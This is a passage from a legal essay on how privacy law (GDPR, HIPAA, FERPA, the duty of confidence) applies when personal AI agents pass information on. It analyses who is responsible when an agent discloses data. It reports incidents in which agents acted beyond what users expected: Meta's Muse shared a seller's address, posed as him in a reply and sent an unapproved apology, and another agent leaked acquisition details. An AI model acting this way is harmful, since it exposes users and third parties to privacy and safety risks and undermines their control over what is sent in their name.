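| Holder | Dana in the US | Dana in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (flow 1) | HIPAA | GDPR |
| University portal (flow 2) | FERPA | GDPR |
| Agent's company, including its memory (flows 1, 2, 3 and 5) | No HIPAA or FERPA duty; FTC rules, some state laws and its own promises | **GDPR** |
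| Model developer (flow 4) | No HIPAA or FERPA duty; contract, consumer law and some state laws | **GDPR** |
| Disability office and lecturer (flows 6 and 7) | FERPA binds the university | GDPR binds the university |
| Travel insurer (flow 8) | GLBA and state insurance law | GDPR |
| Dana | No HIPAA or FERPA duty | No GDPR duty while her use is purely personal |

The two systems differ most in how they treat the agent's company and the model developer. In Ireland, both have duties to Dana from the moment they receive her letter or grades. Her grades also have the same general protection throughout.

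The GDPR also has no gap for corporate affiliates like the one that weakens the GLBA. If Dana's insurer wants to send her letter to an advertising company under the same ownership, that company is a separate controller. Both companies need a legal basis, and because the letter concerns her health, they also need an Article 9 exception. Companies in a group may have a legitimate interest in sharing data for internal administration, but that interest does not satisfy Article 9.

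HIPAA's right to have records sent to an app is better for Dana than the GDPR's right to move data from one controller to another. The GDPR right applies only to data she has provided, and only if the controller relies on consent or a contract to justify processing it. An Irish public hospital will usually rely on its public task instead, and a neurologist's diagnosis isn't something Dana provided. She can still demand a copy and give it to her agent.

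### The person behind the request

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept an address book would need a legal basis for doing so. Dana can therefore read Sam's message, save it and ask her agent to summarise it without becoming a controller.

The Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who published a web page about her colleagues, including one's foot injury. In *Ryneš* (2014), it reached the same result for a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. Dana would probably lose the exemption if her agent posted Sam's message on a public page, or if she used the agent to run a tutoring business.

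The exemption does not extend to the company that supplies the agent. The GDPR's preamble says the law still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. Sam may therefore have GDPR rights against the company but not against Dana, even if she told the agent to forward his message to a mutual friend. This limits the idea that duties follow data, because the person who made the decision may have no duty under the GDPR. The exemption seems right for a friend who gossips, but it was easier to accept before one person could search and redistribute years of private messages with a single request.

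### When data is personal for one holder and not another

The GDPR's obligations travel with the data only if everyone agrees on what counts as personal data. Since September 2025, it has been clear that the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another.

The case began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the auditing firm Deloitte. The SRB had removed the details that directly identified each commenter but kept the means of linking comments to people. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed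 with them, and the SRB went to court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, summarises a ruling on comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected and passed to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The court found that the comments related to the people who wrote them, because personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them. But pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone, and may not be for a recipient that cannot realistically identify the people concerned. The SRB's duty to inform the commenters depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so it should have told them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

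The ruling concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the GDPR uses identical definitions. What Sam wrote about Dana's seizure is information about Dana, but under the court's first finding it is also information about Sam insofar as it expresses his views.

The ruling makes the position of an agent's model developer less certain. Suppose the agent's company replaces Dana's name with a code before it sends her letter to the developer, then puts the name back in the finished email. The letter is personal data for the agent's company throughout, but it might not be for the developer, and then the GDPR would not apply to the developer's handling of it. When the disability office opens the email, the information is clearly personal data again. The same sentence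 could therefore lose and regain protection within seconds, much as the letter loses protection when it leaves HIPAA's coverage.

Removing a name often won't make data anonymous, though. A letter about a student who had a seizure on a certain date, missed a particular exam and cancelled a trip to Lisbon may describe only one person, and an agent with web search might find her. Whether data is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, and better AI models make more means practical. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board opened to public comment, should eventually help companies decide when a person is no longer identifiable.

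### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed to state in Article 4 that whether information is personal data depends on who holds it. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, the Commission presented the change as taking account of the Court of Justice's decisions.

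The provision on later recipients went beyond those decisions. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that a number can be personal data for a business that can link it to an owner, and "indirectly" for the manufacturer that provides it to that business. Suppose an analytics company receives coded summaries of people's medical letters and cannot identify anyone, but sells them to an advertiser that can. The 2023 decision requires the analytics company to treat the summaries as personal data, but under the Commission's wording it could argue that they weren't personal data for the company, so the GDPR's limits on disclosure would not apply to it.

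The EU's data protection authorities and member states objected. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as reported by White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In February 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the new definition. A version of the idea returned in a September draft, which Tar (2026) described in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. Under that draft, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual, but the general definition would stay the same.

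The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to White, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. But Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a German report on the agreement, that the definition is unchanged only on its face. Rudl also reports that the Council would let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, though people could object. That would make it easier for a model developer to justify using Dana's ordinary data for its own purposes.

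None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had no position of its own in late October. Rudl expects one in February 2027, and the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin negotiating only after that. For now, the old definition applies, as the court interpreted it in the SRB case.

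### Can one law suit every setting?

A law that applies to all personal data has to account for neurologists, lecturers, insurers and friends. Some critics think the GDPR tries to do too much. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains that regulators' interpretations have turned it into a "law of everything".

Nissenbaum and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They argue that general privacy laws are likely to be too broad in some settings and too narrow in others, and that lawmakers try to add flexibility through notice and consent. People cannot meaningfully assess all the choices that companies offer them. Even if they could, consent would be the wrong test for many decisions, because privacy also serves social purposes. For example, patients who trust their doctors seek treatment sooner, which also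 benefits people who were never asked for consent.

But the GDPR relies on consent less than this suggests and has many rules for particular settings. A hospital can treat Dana without asking her to consent to each use of her records, because Article 9 has an exception for medical care by people under a duty of professional secrecy. Other provisions deal with employment, journalism, research and religious bodies. Countries can also add conditions for health data. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, for instance, lets insurers process health data when this is necessary and proportionate for an insurance policy, so Dana's travel insurer may not need her explicit consent to read the letter. Consent also doesn't remove the other duties, so even if Dana clicked "agree", the agent's company would still have to limit what it collected and keep it secure.

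This answers the objection fairly well for hospitals and insurers. It works less well for a general-purpose agent, which belongs to no sector with its own exception. The agent's company may process Dana's grades because it has a contract with her, but Article 9 has no contract exception for sensitive data, so the company will usually need her explicit consent to read her neurologist's letter. The GDPR therefore relies on consent when an agent handles sensitive data, which is where Nissenbaum and colleagues' criticism is strongest.

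Sam's message is harder still, because he has no contract with the company, has not consented to anything, and no other exception obviously applies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the Article 9 ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. A chat history could easily be such a set. On a strict reading, Dana's agent might be unable to open the conversation lawfully, even to find the date of her own seizure.

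## Who answers when a personal agent passes information on?

In late September 2026, a stranger came to Matt Robb's apartment building in Toronto to collect a computer keyboard. Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. He had listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, deal with buyers. Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's address and arranged the pickup.

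Robb reviews consumer technology online and had tried the agent as an experiment (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). Late that night, Muse sent him a message with the timings of the visit, which Constantin reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026). The buyer arrived at around 9:15pm and wrote several times. At 9:27, Muse answered "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating, and Muse then sent an apology in Robb's name.

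*Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Robb authorised. He had entered the building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse send replies without his approval. He says he thought Muse would ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address.

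David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first said that in similar reports Meta had looked into, Muse had followed instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there. According to EconoTimes, Singleton later said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

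Both men could be right, because a control can work exactly as designed without making clear to the user what he is agreeing to. When the story broke, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) left open whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. The later account suggests that it used permissions it already had. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) describes the general risk as an agent treating permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or arrange a meeting.

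Robb had entered his address so that some buyer could eventually use it, but he complains that nobody asked him which buyer, or when. Responsibility therefore depends on fairly small facts, and Meta has most of the evidence about them. These facts include what the screen displayed when he chose "Allow Always", whether he could see the template, and whether Meta had led him to expect a separate check before a visit.

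### Five candidates

Meta supplied both the agent and the marketplace in Robb's case. Dana's exam extension involves more organisations, and each controls a different part of what happens.

| Candidate | In Dana's case | What it decides | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Dana | The task, the connected accounts and some permissions | Exactly what the agent will send |
| Deployer | The company that sells the agent | Available connections, default settings, memory, and when the agent must ask | What Dana has promised other people |
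| Model developer | A separate firm | How the model learns to treat sensitive information | Which accounts the text came from |
| Connected service | Hospital, university, messaging company | Whether and how agents can get in | What the agent does with the data afterwards |
| Recipient | Disability office, lecturer, insurer | What it asks for and how it uses the answer | Where the information came from |

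The people and companies behind a personal agent cannot pass the blame to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. That case was relatively easy because the airline's own chatbot was talking to the airline's customer. A personal agent is harder because it writes on behalf of its user but runs on software that another company controls.

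Canada has its own privacy law, but the GDPR has more case law on dividing responsibility among several parties, so suppose Dana is still studying in Dublin.

### Sole and joint control

Parties that make a controller's decisions together are joint controllers. The role depends on who decides in practice, so a company can't avoid it by calling itself a processor in its terms of service. Under the EDPB's general guidelines on controllers, only a controller decides the essential means of processing, such as which data to process, how long to keep it and who may receive it. A processor can choose non-essential means, which are practical details such as the software or the security measures.

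The Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. The company never saw the visitors' personal data, but the court held that it and Facebook were joint controllers. The company had enabled Facebook to place the cookies by creating the page, and its choice of filters for the statistics had influenced how Facebook processed the data. The court added that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller, and that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

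*Fashion ID* (2019) limited how far this responsibility extends. An online clothes shop had embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, since it had chosen to embed the button and benefited from the publicity. It was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that.

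Lawyers therefore have to examine an agent's work one operation at a time, and the result matters for people who want a remedy. Joint controllers must agree on who does what, but a data subject can exercise their rights against any of them. If several parties are responsible for the same harmful processing, the data subject can claim full compensation from one, which can then recover the others' shares.

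### The university's agent and Dana's agent

Responsibility is easier to assign when the agent is an employer's. Suppose the university gives its lecturers an agent for their work email, and the agent forwards Dana's request for a new exam date, with her diagnosis attached, to twelve teaching assistants. The university is the controller because it chose to use an agent for its own work. The lecturer was acting as its employee, and the company that supplied the agent is a processor as long as it handles the email only on the university's instructions. The university is responsible for the disclosure even if nobody there had read the message.

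If the lecturer used the agent to look up a student's address for private reasons, she would probably become a controller herself, though the university might still answer for giving her agent too much access.

With Dana's own agent, the roles are less clear for the most important operation.

| Operation | Who controls it at the university | Who controls it when Dana uses her own agent |
|---|---|---|
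| Reading the mailbox | University | Probably the agent's company |
| Choosing what to send, and to whom | University | **Open to dispute** |
| Saving details in memory | University, if it decides what to keep | Agent's company |
| Training a model for general use | Whichever company decides to do it | Whichever company decides to do it |
| Using the message after it arrives | Recipient | Recipient |

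Dana decided that her insurer should receive a claim. The company that provides her agent will say that it merely carried out her decision, as an email provider does when it delivers a letter she has typed. The preamble to the 1995 European directive that the GDPR replaced supports this comparison. It stated that the controller of a message's contents is normally the sender, not the service that transmits it.

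But an email provider does not write its users' messages. The agent's company decides which accounts the agent can search, what it saves, and when it can send something without asking. Several of these look like decisions about essential means. If choosing filters for audience statistics was enough to make the German company a joint controller, designing the system that selects facts about Dana seems like enough to make the agent's company one too. Robb did not type "Yep I'm here!", and it would be strange to treat him as having decided to send it.

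The company is probably at least a joint controller for what the agent sends. But none of the court's cases concerned an AI agent, and the company would have a stronger argument that it isn't a controller if Dana had read and approved the exact message.

The connected services may have some responsibility too. A messaging company that builds a connection for outside agents resembles the shop in *Fashion ID*, since it lets another company obtain the data and probably benefits. On that reasoning, it could be responsible for releasing Sam's message about his depression to the agent, but not for what the agent did next. The comparison is weaker if the agent logs in with Dana's password instead.

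### When the company says it only follows instructions

Suppose Dana tells her agent to send the insurer "everything about the trip". The agent includes the chat with Sam, and the insurer learns about his depression. Dana owes Sam nothing under the GDPR if this is a purely personal activity. The company that provides the agent argues that it is only a processor acting on her instructions. If the personal exemption applies and the company is right, nobody answers to Sam as a controller for the disclosure.

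The insurer would then be the only controller from which Sam could demand a notice, a copy of his data or its deletion, and it became involved too late to prevent the disclosure. The GDPR relies on controllers to supervise their processors, but Dana is in no position to supervise a technology company, and the law does not require her to do so.

Dana's exemption does not cover her agent's company, because under Recital 18, in the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for personal activity. But the recital does not settle the disputed question of whether the company is a controller or a processor. Recitals also help courts interpret the law but create no duties themselves.

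Two of the court's decisions suggest how it might close the gap. In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, the court thought the fan page owner's responsibility was even greater towards visitors who had no Facebook account. Sam is in a similar position, because he never signed up for the agent and cannot change its settings.

The other decision, *Russmedia* (2025), concerned a Romanian website for classified advertisements. An anonymous user posted a false advertisement that offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The website's operator argued that it merely hosted what users posted. The court held that the operator was a controller too, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and its terms gave it rights to reuse them. The court also held that the operator should have checked for sensitive data before publication. An agent's company might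 similarly have purposes of its own, particularly if its terms let it learn from users' conversations. But a public advertisement can do far more damage than an email to one insurer, so a court might require less of the agent's company.

Even a generous reading of these cases would not cover every agent. Dana could download a free agent such as OpenClaw and run both it and its model on her own laptop. The software's developers would have supplied the means in the everyday sense, but they would never handle her data, so they would be neither controllers nor processors. No company would owe Sam anything under the GDPR until the insurer received his message.

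The household exemption removes only data protection duties. In England, for instance, Sam could in principle sue Dana for misuse of private information. But few people would sue a friend over a careless instruction to software.

### The AI Act's missing deployer

The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap. Its definition of "deployer" excludes anyone who uses an AI system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", so Dana is not a deployer when she asks her agent for help with her exam. Her agent's company is normally a provider, so no one has a deployer's duties in this case. The university would have them when it used an agent for its own work, but its main privacy duty would apply only if the system were high-risk.

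That duty, in Article 26(9), is to use information from the provider when carrying out the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky processing. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will work well for agents. An impact assessment assumes a fairly stable set of operations that an organisation can examine in advance, but it is hard to specify beforehand which personal data a general-purpose agent will process, or why.

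In 2025, a start-up's agent disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. An assessment might have listed this kind of leak as a risk, but it would not have detected that particular email before it went out.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act leaves it "unclear which actor bears responsibility" for privacy risks that arise while people are using an agent. Developers of the most powerful models have duties throughout a model's life, but they usually cannot see how a particular agent uses the model, and the Act does not automatically include privacy among the risks they must address. Providers and deployers of the finished system are closer to the harm, but most of their data duties apply before the system goes into use.

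Some consumer agents could face stricter rules under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Stricter duties for providers would not make Dana a deployer.

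### What regulators said in late 2026

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are there. On December 4, 2026, it revealed that several of them had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. They have now promised not to, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion into the private lives of users and non-users, and "not compliant with the GDPR".

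The statement also recognises Sam's problem. People who write to someone with an agent probably don't know that the agent exists or that it might process their messages. The commission's position is less absolute for health data and other special categories. Companies can use such data for training only if they fully comply with the GDPR, and several have promised not to use it.

This helps Sam with flow 4, where his message reaches the model developer, but not with flow 8. The Data Protection Commission limited its statement to training, so it did not decide who the controller is when an agent forwards a message to an insurer. The Commission is still examining other issues that agents raise.

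The UK's regulator, the ICO, has said more about agents in general. In October 2026, it made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

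The ICO's November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), applied the same principle to companies that let agents run their campaigns. Those companies remain responsible for how they process personal data, and they need evidence of what their suppliers' systems do, not only labels or contractual promises. This confirms the answer for employers but is less useful for Dana, who has no compliance department and did not buy the agent to run a business.

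The ICO seems aware that consumer agents are harder. In October it opened a call for evidence on subjects including who counts as the controller, as Rijo reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator also asked about logs that reveal tampering, ways to identify individual agents, and session isolation, which keeps data from one session out of another. Meta launched Muse in the UK on November 24, four days after the deadline and before any code existed. The ICO published advice for users the same day, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*.

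The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on controllers date from 2021, before companies sold agents like these to consumers. Its 2024 opinion on AI models has a different focus. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an organisation that uses a model may have to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. That does not determine who controls an email the model later writes.

### Should the deployer answer by default?

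The best reason to hold deployers responsible is that they design the defaults. Robb can change his own settings, but Meta can reword the permission prompt for everyone. Arntz cites a report that people downloaded Muse three million times in its first week, so one confusing screen could mislead many people. Making users responsible would give the duty to the people least able to fix the product. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users this way, and that it can work badly when the responsible person lacks practical control.

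Deployers also have the records. Robb learned what his permission covered only after he reviewed the activity with Meta. Sam would have more trouble finding out, because he has no account with the agent's company and may never learn that a disclosure happened. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only with enough information to understand what it did and enough power to intervene. They warn, however, that another company may hold the necessary logs. This is a particular problem for small deployers that rely on a large developer's model.

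A deployer can usually pay compensation as well, and it can spread the cost across its customers. Unlike Dana, it can also negotiate with its suppliers over who bears a loss.

Users should still bear some responsibility. Arntz sensibly advises them to give an agent only the access a task needs, and to require approval before it shares anything sensitive. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". If Dana deliberately tells her agent to send Sam's message to a mutual friend, it would be odd to blame only the company. A company that had to pay for every disclosure a user later regretted might ask for approval so often that the agent became useless.

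The harder objection is that the deployer cannot see the terms on which people first shared each piece of information. Sam may have told Dana over coffee that his depression was a secret, then mentioned it casually in the chat, or he may talk about it openly. The company receives the same text in both cases. Dana knows which is true, and an agent might guess it from the conversation, but the company has no reliable way to check.

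More monitoring would not solve this and could make it worse. Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the logs needed to hold anyone accountable become a form of surveillance. To prove that its agent had handled Sam's message properly, the company might keep another copy and a record of who saw it. Restricting access to the logs and deleting routine entries quickly would reduce the risk, but the company would still know more about Sam than he agreed to.

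It therefore seems much more reasonable to hold a deployer responsible for what it controls than to make it guarantee that every disclosure respects every private understanding. The company can stop its agent from sending another person's health information without asking Dana first, even if it doesn't know what Sam said over coffee. Similarly, Meta did not need to know anything about Robb's private life to make Muse check with him before telling a stranger to come to his home.

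## Can law make a duty follow information to each new recipient?

Once the travel insurer opens the email from Dana's agent, the company behind the agent cannot control what happens to it. If the email includes Sam's message about his depression, his privacy depends on whether the insurer, and anyone it forwards the message to, has a duty to keep it confidential. The GDPR gives each new controller duties of its own but rarely passes on the terms that bound the last one. American redisclosure rules and the English duty of confidence sometimes pass them on. Legal scholars have proposed two broader schemes, one based on contracts and the other on property.

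### American redisclosure rules

Addiction clinics in the US follow some of the country's strictest health privacy rules, known as Part 2 after their place in the federal regulations. According to the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2017), the rules are meant to ensure that a patient's records don't leave him more vulnerable than someone who never sought treatment. They cover clinics that receive federal assistance, including any that participate in Medicare.

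Suppose Sam attends such a clinic for alcoholism and agrees in writing to let it send a letter to a housing charity. Under the eCFR's *Consent requirements*, the clinic must attach a notice that federal law restricts further disclosure, and either a copy of Sam's consent or a clear explanation of its scope. Because the charity received the letter from the clinic with this notice, it has a duty not to pass the letter on without permission. If it forwards the letter to a landlord anyway, it faces the same kinds of penalties as a hospital that violates HIPAA. Sam can complain to HHS, but the rules give him no right to sue.

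A separate restriction binds recipients even if they get no notice. Nobody who obtains the record from the clinic or another lawful holder may use it to investigate or prosecute Sam, or as evidence against him in a civil case, unless he consents or a court allows it. This applies "regardless of the status of the person obtaining the record", and it covers a copy that Sam requested himself. If his agent downloaded the record, storing it on a technology company's servers would not free the police to use it against him. For these uses, the duty follows the record. But the general ban on passing the record on probably would not bind the agent's company, because the clinic need not attach the notice when a patient asks for his own copy.

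HHS loosened the rest of the scheme in *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder (SUD) Patient Records* (2024), a rule that Congress had ordered in 2020. Patients can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital that receives records this way can pass them on under HIPAA's ordinary rules and doesn't have to keep them apart from its other files. The consent form must warn patients that Part 2 may stop protecting records once a recipient passes them on. This retreat is evidence of the drawbacks of making duties follow data. Handling one category of record separately burdens a hospital and can hide an addiction from a doctor about to prescribe opioids.

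FERPA has a simpler restriction, set out in the eCFR's *What limitations apply to the redisclosure of information?* A university can normally disclose an education record only on condition that the recipient will not pass it on without the student's consent, and it must tell the recipient about this condition. The recipient may use the record only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. If Dana's university sent her grades to a scholarship foundation, the foundation could not forward them to an employer without her consent. But the restriction does not apply when a university gives records to the student herself, so it does not cover grades that Dana's own agent downloads.

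Students can complain to the Department of Education but cannot sue. If the department finds that the foundation improperly passed on Dana's grades, the university must deny the foundation access to education records for at least five years, according to the eCFR's *How does the Secretary enforce decisions?* That penalty covers only the university the grades came from, so a company that serves hundreds of universities would lose one customer.

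The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's limits take effect when a company receives the data. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* gives the example of a customer list. A company that receives the list from an unrelated bank to process accounts can use it only for that work, not for marketing. A company that buys the list may use it for its own purposes, but can disclose it to others only if the bank could lawfully have done so. A customer who told the bank not to share her details therefore keeps that protection after the sale. Regulators enforce these limits, and customers generally cannot sue.

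All of these rules depend on a regulated source, such as a clinic, a university or a bank, so they do not cover a fact that one friend tells another in a chat.

### The duty of confidence

Under judge-made English law, a third party who knows that information is confidential generally has a duty not to disclose it, even if he never promised to keep it secret. The House of Lords held this in the leading case, *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), in which the government wanted to stop newspapers from publishing what Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, had disclosed in his memoirs, *Spycatcher*.

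Lord Goff, one of the judges, put the principle more broadly. The duty arises when someone has notice that information is confidential and it would be just to stop him from disclosing it. He treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. His examples were an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window, and a private diary that a passer-by picks up in a public place. The passer-by has signed no contract and belongs to no regulated profession, but he has a duty not to publish the diary. Its owner can sue him for an injunction, damages, or any profit he made.

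Goff also said that the duty does not cover trivia, that a stronger public interest in disclosure can outweigh it, and that it ends once the information is generally accessible. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, *Spycatcher* was on sale around the world, so the judges refused to ban further reports of its contents. *The Sunday Times* still had to hand over its profits from an extract it had printed two days before the American edition appeared.

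A duty of confidence can therefore bind many successive recipients, then end for all of them when one publishes the secret. English courts have since given private facts more lasting protection under the separate law on misuse of private information. In *PJS v. News Group Newspapers* (2016), the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction in place even though foreign media had already published the story.

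American law is less settled. In *The Life, Death, and Revival of Implied Confidentiality* (2012), the privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog examined cases in which people claimed an unspoken agreement to keep something secret. He wrote that courts considered many factors but never organised them, and proposed that they concentrate on how the parties understood the exchange and how unequal they were. The first factor might help Sam if Dana understood that he was confiding in her, but the second does not help him much, since they are friends.

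### What would count as notice to an agent?

An employee at the insurer who reads Sam's message will almost certainly have notice that it is confidential, because a private chat about depression is much like a diary. But the insurer's own agent may extract the travel dates and file the whole email before any person sees it, leaving the insurer with a confidential message that nobody there knows about.

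Courts have said little about this. The closest decision may be *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between computer programs. The Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. Under that test, the insurer would almost never have notice of Sam's message, because no one who built its software had heard of Sam.

It would be better to treat a company as having notice of anything its agent could reliably recognise as confidential, if the company could reasonably have designed the agent to act on that recognition. A company could hardly ignore a letter marked "confidential" just because a machine opens its post. Lord Goff's remark about closing one's eyes to the obvious supports this. If notice required a human reader, companies could avoid the duty by keeping their staff away from the inbox, and a company that built a detector for sensitive messages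 might be worse off than one that didn't.

This test would give the company behind a popular agent notice of millions of secrets. That seems tolerable if the duty is modest, meaning the agent can read Sam's message for Dana but cannot send it to someone else without a good reason. The test would still miss secrets that the text doesn't reveal.

### A chain of contracts

Contracts could also pass confidentiality from one recipient to the next, as *Chain-Link Confidentiality* (Hartzog, 2012) proposed. Each contract would include at least three kinds of term: limits on how the recipient uses the information, a requirement to bind future recipients to the same limits, and a requirement to keep the chain going. The company behind Dana's agent might promise her that it will use the neurologist's letter only for her errands. It would then have to get the same promise from the model developer, which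 would have to get it from its own cloud provider.

Each company becomes bound when it accepts the contract. Normally, only the party it made the promise to can sue, so Dana could sue the cloud provider only if the contracts gave her that right. The EU's standard contracts for data exports give data subjects such rights.

Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, compares the scheme to Creative Commons licences, some of which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. Hartzog modelled it on HIPAA's chain of business associates, but HHS can punish those companies directly, whereas a chain of contracts alone depends on each party's willingness to enforce them.

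### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014, a quiz app collected Facebook data that ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. SCL Elections, which worked with the firm, had approached the academic Aleksandr Kogan because he already had a suitable app. He set up a company for the project and changed the app to collect data about its users and their friends, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Alexsandr Kogan and Alexander Nix*.

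According to the FTC figures in Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app directly, and the app took data about another 50 to 65 million of their friends. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* reports that Facebook put the number of people affected at up to 87 million.

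Two promises should have protected the people whose data Kogan's app collected. The app falsely promised its users that it would not collect their names or other identifying information. Almost half of them had at first refused to share their profiles, and the FTC alleged that the promise was meant to reassure them. Kogan had also accepted Facebook's terms for developers, which Facebook maintains he broke by giving the data to Cambridge Analytica (Abelson, Ledeen and colleagues, *Blown to Bits*). He promised nothing to the users' friends, who made up more than 99 per cent of the people affected.

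That left Facebook to enforce its own terms. It knew about the misuse by December 2015, but the UK's data protection regulator found that it "did not do enough" to make sure that everyone who still had the data deleted it, the South China Morning Post reported. Cambridge Analytica used the data to generate personality scores, which it matched with US voter records. It declared bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, according to the FTC (2019). The FTC ordered it to delete the data, and anything developed from it, in December 2019, four years after Facebook discovered the misuse.

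The UK regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law at the time. Facebook paid without admitting liability, in a settlement described in Hunton's *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*. Edwin Coe's *The Long Arm of Data Privacy* explains that the app's breach of Facebook's own requirements was no defence. The law firm Bird & Bird considered the decision relevant to any platform that makes personal data available to others. A messaging company that lets outside agents connect to its users' chats is such a platform, and would be unwise to rely on the agent companies' promises without checking that they keep them.

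Hartzog's scheme would have required Kogan to bind Cambridge Analytica to Facebook's limits. But he was collecting the data for that firm's use, so neither had any reason to write or enforce such a term. A chain of contracts is weakest where both parties to one of the contracts want to break it. It would be much stronger if a statute imposed the terms regardless of what the parties wrote and let the people in the data sue any holder. The friends whose data Kogan collected would still have needed to find out that Cambridge Analytica had it.

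### Limits that run with the data

Property law can bind people to duties they never agreed to. If a field has a public path across it, whoever buys the field must let walkers through. In *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data*, Schwartz (2004) proposes that limits on use and transfer "run with" personal data in the same way. A company could use the data for the purpose of the original deal, but any unrelated use, or any transfer to an unaffiliated company, would require the active agreement of the person the data describes. She could not sign away this protection in advance.

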